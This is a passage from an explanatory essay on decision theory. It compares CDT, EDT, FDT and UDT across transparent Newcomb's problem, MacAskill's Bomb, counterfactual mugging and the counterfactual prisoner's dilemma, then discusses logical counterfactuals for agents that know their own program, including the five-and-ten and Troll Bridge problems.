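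The "why ain'cha rich?" objection therefore applies to EDT as well, because a good predictor expects EDT's followers to take both boxes and leaves the large one empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the transparent version to separate the dispute about evidence and causes from one about how an agent should use what it observes. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers in Schwarz's undergraduate class agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box in the transparent version. Their reasoning cannot have been EDT's, since EDT recommends taking both.

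FDT evaluates the choice by including the possibility that the box is empty. Let p be the probability that the predictor correctly foresees what the player would do on seeing the million. Assume that she takes the $1,000 whenever she finds the large box empty. Her average winnings are then:

If she would take the million alone: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

If she would take both: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000

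At 99% accuracy, these come to $990,010 and $11,000. The first is larger whenever p exceeds about 0.50025, so FDT favours leaving the $1,000 even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance.

A player who sees the million knows that her box isn't empty. Suppose half of all players would take the million alone, half would take both boxes, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. Of every 100 players who see the million, 99 take it alone and get $1,000,000, and one takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Drescher's claim that people who accept his argument fare better is therefore true across everyone who plays, because one-boxers are far more likely to find the million, but false among players who see it, because two-boxers in that group get $1,000 more.

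If the predictor is perfect, Drescher can say that no player has ever left with $1,001,000. A two-boxer can give the usual reply that this shows only which players get to see the million.

Drescher extends the argument to helping other people. You may already know that others have helped you, and they may never learn whether you help anyone in turn. He thinks you can still have a reason to help, for the sake of help you have already received, if their choices were related to yours as the prediction is related to the player's choice. This conclusion is more attractive than leaving $1,000 on a table, but it depends on the same disputed kind of counterfactual. Ordinary people's choices are also much less closely related to each other than a good prediction is to a player's choice.

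### Erasing what the player has seen

With a perfect predictor, only one choice is consistent with the description of the problem. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* (2019), Chris Leong identifies three assumptions that can't all be true if the player takes both boxes: she sees the million, the million is there only if the predictor expected her to take it alone in this situation, and the predictor is perfect. Leong therefore suggests asking whether she made the best choice, instead of which choice she should make. To compare her choice with an alternative, we have to give up one of the assumptions.

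Leong's earlier approach was to erase information from the problem until more than one choice was possible. What the player saw in the large box was the natural information to erase. She might then have seen a full box and taken only that box, for $1,000,000, or seen an empty box and received $1,000 or nothing. The first outcome is the best of these, so she chose well by taking only the full box.

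Leong came to doubt this explanation because it requires the player to forget the most obvious fact in front of her. The revised account replaces the assumption "she sees a full box" with "she sees a full box, or the predictor simulates her seeing one". A two-boxer can satisfy the second half while the real box stays empty. This leaves the possible outcomes unchanged but makes it easier to argue that the problem hasn't changed, since the predictor was going to simulate her anyway. Leong concludes that we should ask which assumption to relax, and that the word "erase" can be misleading.

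One reader wrote a short computer program to show that two-boxing was consistent all along. In the program, the predictor shows a simulated agent a full box, the agent takes both, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. Leong agreed that the program worked, but pointed out that it already included the change that needed defending, which was the addition of a simulation. In the usual description of the problem, you see a full box, and there is no mention of a simulation of you seeing one. Leong thinks people relax this assumption by social convention, and that the choice to do so cannot be derived from mathematics.

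That makes the account a weak argument for leaving the $1,000. A two-boxer can keep the assumption that the player sees the million and relax the assumption that the predictor is perfect. If the predictor sometimes errs, a real player can see the million, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Convention may indicate which comparison people usually have in mind, but it doesn't show that a rational player should make that comparison. And if the problem specifies a predictor that is only 99% accurate, both choices are consistent with what she sees, so no assumption has to be relaxed. People still disagree about the $1,000 in that case, which suggests that the disagreement doesn't come from the impossibility of two-boxing.

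Leong also doubts that the player could be the simulation. Leong grants that an agent may be unable to tell from the inside whether she is simulated, but says that someone looking at the whole universe could, just as an atom-for-atom forgery of Michael Jackson's autograph is still a forgery. That doesn't help the player, who can't see the whole universe when she chooses. Leong's better objection is that a predictor may need to model only the parts of her mind that affect the choice. If such a partial model has no experiences, a player who has them knows that she is real.

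### MacAskill's Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which an agent following FDT fares much worse. You face two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put no bomb there if the simulation took Left.

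| | Bomb in Left | No bomb in Left |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | You burn to death | You lose nothing |
| Take Right | You lose $100 | You lose $100 |

The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. You read in a note that it predicted you would take Right, and that there is therefore a bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will predict your choices again, so you have no reputation to protect.

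CDT and EDT both recommend Right, because the bomb is in Left and paying $100 is better than burning to death. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If your decision function returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, so the predictor would not have placed the bomb and you would save $100.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should choose the act with the best result. Taking Left violates this principle, and several readers pointed out that leaving $1,000 beside a visible million does too. Anyone who accepts Drescher's conclusion has already rejected the principle, so they can't use it as a reason not to take Left.

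Bomb has the same structure as the case in which the predictor simulates a player facing an empty box. Someone who would leave the $1,000 even when the box is empty will almost never find it empty, and someone who would take Left even with a bomb in it will almost never find a bomb. Each policy does well because the situation in which it looks terrible rarely arises.

The average cost of each policy shows how strong this consideration is. Someone who would take Right pays $100, while someone who would take Left pays nothing unless the predictor errs. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, the Left policy costs D divided by a trillion trillion on average, which is less than $100 as long as D is less than a hundred trillion trillion.

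Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, defends FDT on these grounds. He compares objecting to Left with objecting to an excellent bet because the gambler happened to lose. He thinks a decision problem should come with some way of predictably putting agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do under that procedure. The procedure in Bomb almost never puts a person who would take Left in front of a bomb. Another commenter made a similar comparison with passengers on a plane that crashes, whose decision to fly may have been sensible even though it killed them.

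But the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, while the reader of the note chooses afterwards, when she can still avoid the bomb for $100. A passenger who learned at the gate that her plane would crash would not board it just because flying is usually safe. Demski's calculation is a good reason to have been someone who would take Left. It is a reason for the reader to take Left now only if she is still choosing her policy, including its effect on the predictor.

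MacAskill would evaluate agents and acts separately, as defenders of CDT do when they approve of a disposition to one-box but not of the act. It could then be best to be the kind of person who takes Left, even though anyone who faces a bomb should take Right. Demski objects to this separation because he thinks the best decision procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should select the best acts. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests that the disputed recommendations would be less counterintuitive if people described them as cooperation with one's past self instead of as decision theory. That description makes taking Left easier to understand, but the agent never actually made a promise to her past self, and such a promise would seem a poor reason to burn to death.

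### Whether the reader of the note is the simulation

The predictor ran a simulation, so the person reading the note might be inside it. Whether this helps depends on what the predictor showed the simulated reader, which MacAskill does not specify. One commenter noticed that the description could be circular, because the prediction depends on how the reader responds to the note and the note depends on the prediction. A rule like Drescher's removes the circularity by having the predictor always simulate the reader seeing a bomb in Left and reading that the prediction was Right.

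Under this rule, the commenter who proposed the simulation reply thinks she should take Left because she is almost certainly the simulation. If she is going to take Left, the odds that she is simulated are indeed about a trillion trillion to one, because the simulated reader always sees the note, whereas the real one sees it only if the predictor has made an error. But if she is going to take Right, the predictor foresees this and leaves the real reader the same note, so the odds are even. By taking Left, she would then accept a 50% chance of burning to death for a 50% chance of saving the real reader $100.

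So a follower of CDT has good reason to take whichever box she expects to take, Left or Right. This differs from the transparent Newcomb's problem, where even odds of being the copy were more than enough to favour taking one box. EDT gives a single answer. Taking Left would be overwhelming evidence that she was the simulation, so EDT now favours Left, as long as she cares about the real reader's $100 and the simulation ends before the fire starts.

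A reader who cares only about herself should take Right. As another commenter argued, if she is the simulation, she has nothing at stake because she will vanish once she has chosen, and if she is real, Left will kill her. Someone else replied that before opening her eyes she would have wanted to bind herself to Left. That may be true, but she didn't bind herself, and her selfish reason for taking Right still holds.

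The simulation reply fails if the predictor showed the simulated reader no note and no bomb. Anyone who finds a note and a bomb then knows that she is real and should take Right. FDT also recommends Right, because the predictor modelled what she would do without the note, and her response to the note is a different output of her decision function. A simulated reader who saw that Left was empty would have taken it, so the bomb must result from a very rare error. MacAskill's objection to FDT also fails in this version, since FDT no longer recommends burning to death.

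The objection is strongest if the predictor worked out her response to the note without running a simulation, perhaps by following her reasoning on paper. She then knows she is real. CDT and EDT recommend Right, and so does the commenter who proposed the simulation reply. But FDT still recommends Left, because the prediction depended on the function she is now computing. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) uses this kind of dependence to defend FDT against Bomb, and the defence does not require her to be unsure whether she is real.

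One commenter suggested that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious, whatever form it took. This is somewhat plausible for a predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, but the case against FDT doesn't need such accuracy. Another commenter, who thought that tiny chances of a terrible death distort people's judgment, proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. Someone who would take Left then loses, on average, $1,000 multiplied by the error rate, while taking Right costs $100, so FDT favours Left whenever the predictor errs less than 10% of the time. A predictor that inaccurate could work without a conscious copy. The player would then know that she was real and that the fine was in Left, and under FDT she should still pay $1,000 instead of $100.

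## Paying for a reward in a situation that did not happen

People who would leave $1,000 beside a visible million usually find the million there. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which someone is asked to pay without having received any such reward. A reliable and completely honest predictor tells you that he tossed a fair coin and it landed tails, so he is asking you for $100. If it had landed heads, he would have given you $10,000, provided he had predicted that you would pay after tails. You knew nothing about this game until he told you the result, and nothing else will change if you pay.

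Nesov ruled out some easy reasons for paying. You will never meet the predictor again, so you have no reputation to build. On one interpretation of quantum physics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some world, so you might pay in the hope that your counterparts in other worlds get the money. Nesov therefore stipulated that the coin lands tails in nearly all of those worlds.

### Before and after the toss

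| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Anyone who heard about the game before the toss would want to be someone who pays. The predictor does not have to be perfect. If he is right about payers and refusers with the same probability r, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505.

But you heard about the game after the toss, when you could no longer win anything. Paying doesn't cause you to receive $10,000, and it isn't evidence that you will, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0 under both CDT and EDT. According to LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of either theory would refuse, even though they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises the question of where the two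 probabilities of 0.5 in the calculation come from. Those probabilities applied only until the predictor told you how the coin had landed.

The usual taunt against two-boxers, that one-boxers end up richer, doesn't work well in Nesov's game. In Newcomb's problem, a good predictor ensures that one-boxers rarely find an empty box. In Nesov's game, half of all players are asked to pay whatever their policy, and among them the refusers are $100 better off. After the coin lands tails, a player would therefore be glad to discover that she is a refuser, whereas a player facing Newcomb's opaque box would hope to be a one-boxer.

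If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused to pay. Paying would then save you $900. Nesov's player had no chance to sign such a contract.

One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying the predictor seem more ordinary. A company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. When only two tickets are left, the company comes to your house. One of the two is the winner, but nobody knows which. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks you for $100. Most people would probably pay, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. The cases differ, though, because Bob spent $100 on your behalf and will still be your neighbour tomorrow, while the predictor has spent nothing and is about to leave.

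### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that you should follow the policy that looks best by the probabilities you had before you observed anything. It comes from Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai imagines the agent as a program that must choose an output, given an input that contains everything it remembers and perceives. The world is another program, which runs the agent's program in one or more places. The agent works out what would happen in the world if it returned each possible output.

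In Dai's treatment of Nesov's game, the agent starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends up with nothing after one result of the toss and $10,100 after the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. The agent never reduces the probability of the other result to zero, so it pays.

The agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white ones, and the agent earns points for accurately estimating the probability that the next ball is red. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those left, so after one red ball the agent answers 4/9, the same answer as ordinary belief updating. The two ways of reasoning give different answers only when the agent's response to one observation affects the outcome in a situation where it would have observed something else.

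Dai's original agent chose an output for the input it had received. In a later version, which McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out, the agent first assigns an expected utility to every policy f:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The sum is over the possible histories of the world, E. M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows policy f, and U(E) is how good that history would be. The agent finds the policy with the highest sum and returns the output that policy gives for its actual input.

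*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that choosing a policy isn't enough to make you pay. If you compare the policies "pay after tails" and "refuse after tails" but still take into account that the coin landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings you nothing. To pay, you also have to stop conditioning on the toss. FDT also stops conditioning on it, so it agrees with UDT here.

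Under UDT, the person who sees tails does all the thinking. No earlier self ever thought about the game, so she is not obeying an earlier decision. She works out what would have been best from the point of view she had before she saw tails.

She also has to decide how much of her knowledge to set aside. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second being, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first predictor. Suppose she is sure to meet one of the two, and it will be No-mega with probability p. A policy of paying is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. If she can reject this calculation because she has met the predictor and not No-mega, it is unclear why she can't also use the fact that the coin landed tails.

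Another reader replied that No-mega has an equally likely opposite, who rewards people who would have paid, so the two cancel out. That seems reasonable, but it makes the decision depend on what you once thought about beings you have never met. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related limit: UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise.

### If the predictor runs a simulation

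Suppose that, after heads, the predictor finds out what you would do by running a conscious simulation of you. He tells the simulation that the coin landed tails and asks it for $100. Each result of the toss then leads to one request, so when you hear the request you might reasonably think it equally likely that you are the real person or the simulation. If you are real, paying costs you $100. If you are the simulation, paying causes the predictor to give the real person $10,000. For someone who cares about the real person's money, the causal value of paying is

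½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950

This is what the policy was worth before the toss. You may be the simulation when you decide, and CDT favours paying if the probability of that is above 1/101, or about 1%.

The two calculations can give different answers. Suppose the predictor asks for $101, offers $100, and runs two simulations after heads. An agent who reasons like people who answer 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem will think she has a ⅔ chance of being a simulation. If she also expects all her counterparts to choose as she does, paying seems worth ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101, a gain of $33. But a policy of paying loses 50 cents per game on average. An agent who follows UDT refuses, because she counts the money once for each result of the toss, not once for each person who hears the request.

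*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) raises further difficulties. Nesov's predictor is supposed to be completely honest, but he would be lying if he told a simulation that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. He could also simulate someone who has no reason to help you. If you want paperclips, he could simulate someone who reasons exactly as you do but wants staplers, and see whether that person pays for a chance of more staplers. A follower of CDT who might be that simulation would gain nothing by paying.

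### If the predictor only reasons about you

A predictor who works out your choice on paper makes no copy of you, so you are the real person. The only one who could benefit from your paying is a counterfactual version of you who saw the coin land heads, and who does not exist and never will.

*Embedded Agency* gives a more everyday case with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. He then states his probability, p, that it is high, and she loses p² dollars. They play only once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she has a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she is someone who would show a low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she would lose a dollar on a high card and 50 cents on average. If she is someone who never shows a card, Bob can only say 0.5, and she loses 25 cents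 whichever card she draws.

When Alice has a low card and hides it, she pays 25 cents to benefit a version of herself with a high card, who doesn't exist. This seems less strange than handing $100 to a predictor, perhaps because card players are used to keeping secrets and usually play more than once. But in a single game, she has the same reason to show the card as you have to keep your $100.

The argument that you should pay because you might be a simulation fails if the predictor reasons about you without simulating you. An argument from commitment still works for some people. *Disentangling four motivations* describes an agent who sees that many situations like this may arise and resolves now to act in each as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. She doesn't have to foresee Nesov's game in particular. If the resolution changes how she behaves and predictors can detect it, CDT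 and EDT both favour making it.

If you had not made the resolution by the time the request came, it gives you no reason to pay. CDT and EDT differ in an intermediate case. Suppose the predictor examined you on Monday, you made the resolution on Tuesday, and he tossed the coin on Wednesday. If you made it for causal reasons, you would refuse to pay, because it can't have affected what the predictor found on Monday. If you made it on EDT's grounds, you might pay, because making it was evidence of what he found.

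Another argument for paying applies to people who care about what happens in situations that don't occur. They have a reason to pay even if nobody has simulated them, provided they think in evidential or functional terms. On a strictly causal view, paying does nothing for someone in another possible situation. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), a statistics paper, shows that preferences about what would have happened can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice under risk, if the description of each outcome includes what would have happened. This makes the preferences permissible, but it doesn't give people who lack them a reason to pay.

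The direct argument for UDT also still holds, because the average is $4,950 however the predictor makes his prediction. *SUDT* defends the updateless answer in a similar problem with the idea of "l-zombies", selves that are logically possible but that nobody ever runs, and then argues that the defence works even if there are no l-zombies. But you will find the average a convincing reason to pay only if you already accept that you should choose by the probabilities you had before the toss, which someone who refuses to pay denies.

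### The case for keeping the money

Someone who refuses to pay agrees that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. But it landed tails, so she has missed out on nothing, and paying would lose her a real $100 without making anyone better off. Schwarz prefers to compare results within the given decision problem, and by that standard she comes out $100 ahead by refusing.

Defenders of paying often answer that you should want to be the sort of person who pays after tails, and that you can't be that sort of person unless you actually pay. One reader of Nesov's post described a case in which the predictor is about to announce that the coin landed heads and that he would have given you $10,000 if you had been willing to pay after tails. The reader argued that you would certainly wish you had been willing. Another reader replied that this is a different situation, because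 in Nesov's game the coin has already landed tails.

The case for refusing becomes stronger when agreeing does more harm. In another reader's version, the predictor would have explained how to build a safe superintelligent AI if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, so he asks you to murder 15 people. The policy of agreeing might save far more lives on average than it takes. But the 15 victims are real, and refusing doesn't increase the danger to the people whom the explanation would have saved. At least one reader said he would agree. Others answered that anyone who believed she faced such a choice was more likely to have gone insane than to be right. That is sensible, but it doesn't address what she should do if she is sane.

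The disagreement largely disappears if the game will be repeated. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky has argued for paying in that case because it makes a reward in the next round more likely, and CDT seems to recommend paying too.

### A digit of pi

Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin toss, which could have gone the other way, with a digit of pi, which is the same in every possible world. The predictor looks up the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8, and asks you for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, he would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid if it was even. Before you knew the digit, you would have thought odd and even equally likely, so a policy of paying would again have seemed worth $4,950.

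It is also harder to explain what the predictor predicts. If the next digit is 5, which is odd, he has to work out whether you would have paid if it had been even. He can't just run your reasoning, because you might calculate the digit and get 5. Someone who pays only when the digit is odd would then pass his test and receive $10,000 without ever having to pay when a digit was even. Nesov's predictor instead finds the part of your program that checks whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with "even", and sees whether the rest of the program pays.

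One reader asked whether you should also pay if the predictor used the number 0 instead of the digit of pi, and offered a reward if 0 was odd. The reader argued that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, so the result would depend on how the predictor was built. Nesov replied that your knowledge of one distant digit is held in a single place in your mind and could be changed without affecting anything else, whereas the fact that 1 is odd affects far more of what you think. This makes the digit of pi a clearer case than the number 1, but the difference seems to be one of degree, with no obvious point at which the question stops making sense.

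One objection in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* is that if you check the digit yourself and it is odd, there is no fact about what you would have done after correctly verifying that it was even. If you rely on the predictor's word instead, he can work out what you would have done by considering how you would respond to a false report.

The editing also makes it uncertain again who is making the decision. If the predictor runs the edited program, and that program is conscious, a player whose calculation gives "even" can't tell whether the digit is even or someone has tampered with her calculation. As a commenter pointed out, she can then have a reason to pay while believing that the digit could not have been different.

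If nobody runs the edited program, fewer arguments for paying apply than in the coin case. *Disentangling four motivations* finds it nonsensical to care for its own sake about a logically impossible world. A person might care about possible worlds in which the predictor offered the reward for an even digit instead, but that is a different game. A resolution can still give her a reason to pay if she made it before she learned the digit, but not if she already knew it. Few people would pay because the first decimal digit of pi, which is 1, might have been even.

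If an agent following UDT keeps the probabilities it had before it did any mathematics, it must go on paying for rewards in impossible situations, even once the impossibility is obvious. It could instead revise those probabilities as it calculates, but that is the updating UDT was meant to avoid, and someone has to specify when the agent should do it.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A refuser's main principle is that only actual outcomes matter. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which Chris Leong and another forum member, Cousin_It, devised independently, is meant to show that this principle can cost her money in the actual world. Leong (2026), in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, restates the original version. The predictor tosses a coin, tells you the result, and asks you for $100 whichever way it landed. He then gives you $10,000 if he predicted that you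 would have paid after the other result. With a perfect predictor, the four policies bring:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after either result | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the coin lands heads, a player who treats her response to tails as a separate fact that she can't influence will reason that refusing saves her $100. She would reason the same way after tails, so she gets nothing however the coin lands. Someone who pays after either result gets $9,900 for certain, whereas payers in Nesov's game do better only on average.

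Leong's refined version changes the amounts to make the mistake more striking. The predictor writes down his prediction of what you would have done after the other result, seals it in an envelope, and asks you for $1. If he predicted that you would have refused, he does $1 million worth of damage to you.

One reader still refused to pay, because any punishment seemed to depend on the reader's other self, who did not exist and so could not be punished. This overlooks the envelope, which is on the table in the actual world. Someone who refuses for this reason would also have refused after the other result, so the predictor will have written "refuse", and the damage will be real. Another reader objected that the new version turned a bribe into extortion, which may be worth resisting to discourage it. Leong responded by adding to the scenario that nobody will ever find out and that refusing can't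 deter the predictor.

A player can pay in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma and refuse in Nesov's game. She reasons the same way after heads as after tails, so her two responses match as reliably as the choices of two identical programs. Under EDT or FDT, she can pay after heads because paying goes with a prediction that she would have paid after tails, and she herself receives $10,000 because of that prediction. She doesn't have to care about the person who would have seen tails, who is the only one who stands to gain in Nesov's game.

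## A robot that has read its own program

Nesov's predictor has to work out what a player would have done in a mathematically impossible case, where an odd digit of pi is even. An agent that knows its own program faces the same difficulty, even without a predictor, when it asks what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Suppose an agent discovers that it is a robot running a deterministic program, A. It thinks it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it repeatedly runs A on a computer with the inputs it had when it chose, and A returns X every time. But the robot remembers having had a choice, and it would like to keep believing that it could have done Y. Jessica Taylor devised this example in 2020 to criticise an idea that FDT relies on.

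If the robot could have done Y, there should be a possible world in which the same program, A, receives the same inputs and returns Y. But arithmetic determines what A returns for given inputs, just as it determines the answer to 678 × 987, so the output is the same in every possible world. "If A had returned Y" is therefore a logical counterfactual, meaning that its "if" part is mathematically impossible.

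In Suzie's bet, a slight difference in the past or the laws of nature could allow the other choice. In the robot's case, a small miracle in its circuits could make its arm do Y, but A would still return X, and the robot would have failed to carry out its program. The arm doing Y is enough for CDT, but FDT requires the program itself to return something else.

Anyone can find out what the robot would have done if it had seen something different by running A with other inputs. The problem arises when we keep the program and inputs the same but suppose a different output. The robot has to do this even before it acts. If it is going to do X, every world in which A returns Y is impossible, yet the robot needs a value for doing Y to compare it with X.

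### Supposing that a program returns something else

One response is to accept logical counterfactuals and look for a way to evaluate them. Ordinary logic can't do this, because anything follows from a contradiction. If A does not in fact return Y, then assuming that it does implies both that the robot gets a million dollars and that it gets nothing.

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a "counterpossible". In *Counterpossibles in Science*, Jenny argues that some counterpossibles are false, contrary to the usual view that all are true, and that mathematicians depend on the difference between the true ones and the false ones. The validity problem is to determine whether a sentence of logic is true under every interpretation, and the halting problem is to determine whether a program ever stops. No program can solve either problem in every case. Jenny holds that if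 a program could solve the validity problem, one could also solve the halting problem, but that it is false that one could then identify every truth of arithmetic.

Theorists can settle these statements because they have an exact way to test them. They imagine a program that can consult an "oracle", a black box that always answers questions about validity correctly, and work out what else the program could then do. Someone could treat the robot similarly by taking a program that describes the whole world, replacing A with a black box wherever the program runs it, and seeing what happens when the box returns X and when it returns Y.

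The result depends on how she has written the program for the world. Suppose that A returns 5, and consider two descriptions of how many dollars the robot gets:

Payoff = A

Payoff = A + 7 × (A − 5)

Both descriptions give $5, because A − 5 is zero. But if a box that returns 10 replaces A, the first gives $10 and the second gives $45. She could make the second give any amount by changing the 7. The two descriptions agree about everything that actually happens, so arithmetic alone doesn't determine which of them to use.

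She could forbid such rewriting and replace A only where its exact code appears, but then she would miss a twin that ran the same procedure in another programming language. A comment on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* argues that solving the problem of impossible suppositions in the form FDT's 2017 paper requires would yield only "Self-FDT", under which an agent would reliably cooperate only with exact copies of its own source code.

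### Whether FDT is well defined

Supporters of FDT acknowledge this gap. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a defence of the theory, grants that a full statement of it will require accounts of both logical counterfactuals and the similarity of algorithms. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists the missing account as one of FDT's main challenges, alongside its counterintuitive advice in cases like MacAskill's Bomb. The dispute is over whether the missing account has yet to be worked out or whether there is no such account to find.

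jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, takes the second position. (Taylor posts under this name.) The argument concerns only FDT as its 2017 formula defines it, and leaves aside UDT, timeless decision theory and versions of EDT that treat a choice as evidence about mathematics.

The formal set-up starts with a mathematical theory, T, that can reason about programs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is strong enough. T contains statements of two kinds, here in ordinary symbols:

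M(i)↓ : program M eventually halts when given input i

M(i) = o : program M, given input i, halts and returns o

T must be consistent and prove every true statement of these kinds. This is a weak requirement, because running a program until it halts proves that it halts. A "computational logical counterfactual" is a false supposition about whether a program halts or what it returns. The term also covers suppositions that plainly and provably imply a false supposition of this kind.

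Let s stand for everything the robot had seen when it chose. A(s) = X is true, so T proves it. Arithmetic also proves that a program cannot return two outputs for the same input. Adding A(s) = Y to T therefore produces a contradiction, and the enlarged theory proves every statement, including every statement about how much money the robot would get.

Some false suppositions about programs are consistent with T. For example, a program might search for a contradiction in T and halt only if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove this. Adding the false claim that the program halts therefore leaves T consistent. This doesn't help the robot, because a robot that has acted was running a program that halted, and T can prove what such a program outputs.

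jessicata concludes that computational logical counterfactuals do not exist. FDT needs them, so it is ill-defined, and no amount of further work will make it precise. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty in one part of their paper as "technical rather than philosophical", and jessicata argues that it is philosophical too, even for readers who reject the stronger conclusion.

The comparison with causation supports this. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with explaining how to work out a causal graph from observation and experiment, and admit that nobody has done the same for their graphs. An experimenter can flip a switch to learn whether it controls a lamp, but no one can make A return Y and watch what changes.

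A defender of FDT can reply that people reasoned well about causes for thousands of years before Pearl. *Cheating Death in Damascus* adds that the classic decision problems do not require a full theory of logical counterfactuals. When two identical robots sit in separate rooms, everyone can see where the shared program runs, and nobody would choose the description with the 7 in it. But EDT also recommends cooperating in that case, so people's agreement about it is weak evidence that they are tracking something only FDT describes. FDT needs its own kind of dependence most where it disagrees with EDT, as in the bomb case, and people's intuitions about those cases conflict.

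*Contaminated Worlds Theory* is more hopeful and suggests strictly separating statements inside an agent's model from statements about real mathematics, so that "A returns Y" could be true in the model but false outside it. FDT might be limited enough in scope for this to work, though the paper acknowledges that the proposal is speculative. Any such model would still need rules for which other facts change along with A's output, and FDT lacks them.

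### Uncertainty in place of counterfactuals

Another response, which its supporters call counterfactual nonrealism, is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. The robot did X, and certain things followed. Before it acted, it didn't know what it would do, so both options were possible as far as it could tell. On this view, that uncertainty is all the robot needs in order to choose.

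The robot can reason with plain conditionals, such as "if I do X, I will get at least $5", and choose the act with the best guaranteed result. Logicians count a plain conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. Once the robot has acted, or a faster computer has worked out what it will do, every conditional about the other option is true and therefore useless for comparing the options. This makes it hard for anyone who knows more than the robot did to say whether the robot chose well.

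A worse problem arises if the robot becomes certain of its choice too early. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it first proves that it will take the $5, it can validly derive that taking the $10 would bring it nothing. It could also derive that taking the $10 would bring it a million dollars, but it may never look for that proof. Since $5 is better than nothing, it takes the $5, which makes its original conclusion true.

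It may seem that an agent would have to be badly designed to prove such a thing in the first place. In fact a reasonable-looking design can lead to it. Let P be the statement "if I take the $10, I will get nothing". Suppose that the agent takes the $5 if it can prove P and otherwise takes the $10, and that it knows its own program. It can reason as follows:

1. Suppose I can prove P.
2. Then my program will make me take the $5.
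3. In that case I will not take the $10, so P is true, because its "if" part is false.
4. Therefore, if I can prove P, then P is true.

By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system of this kind that can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" can also prove P. So the agent proves P and takes the $5. Every step is valid, and none refers to the amount of money the other choice offers.

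A common remedy is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take one option must immediately take the other. A consistent agent with this rule will never prove what it is about to do. The argument above then fails at its second step, because the agent can't prove that the chicken rule won't apply, and so can no longer prove that it will take the $5 after proving P.

The chicken rule creates a new weakness, known as Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses only because the rule forced it to. The agent can use Löb's theorem in a similar way to prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it doesn't cross, even though crossing for ordinary reasons would have been safe.

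Using probabilities does not automatically avoid the difficulty either. As with EDT, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 would have to divide by zero to calculate what to expect from the $10. Some philosophers treat the probability of one thing given another as basic, rather than calculating it by division. The agent could then expect $10 from an option it was sure it would reject. But someone would still have to explain why the agent should expect $10 rather than nothing, and that explanation might well amount to a counterfactual.

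transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, points to a more practical solution. In this story, a customer in the asteroid belt orders from a delivery robot that guarantees the shortest route. The robot launches the pizza on a path that takes an hour. The customer sues, and shows the court a simulation in which a different launch velocity gets the pizza there in 15 minutes.

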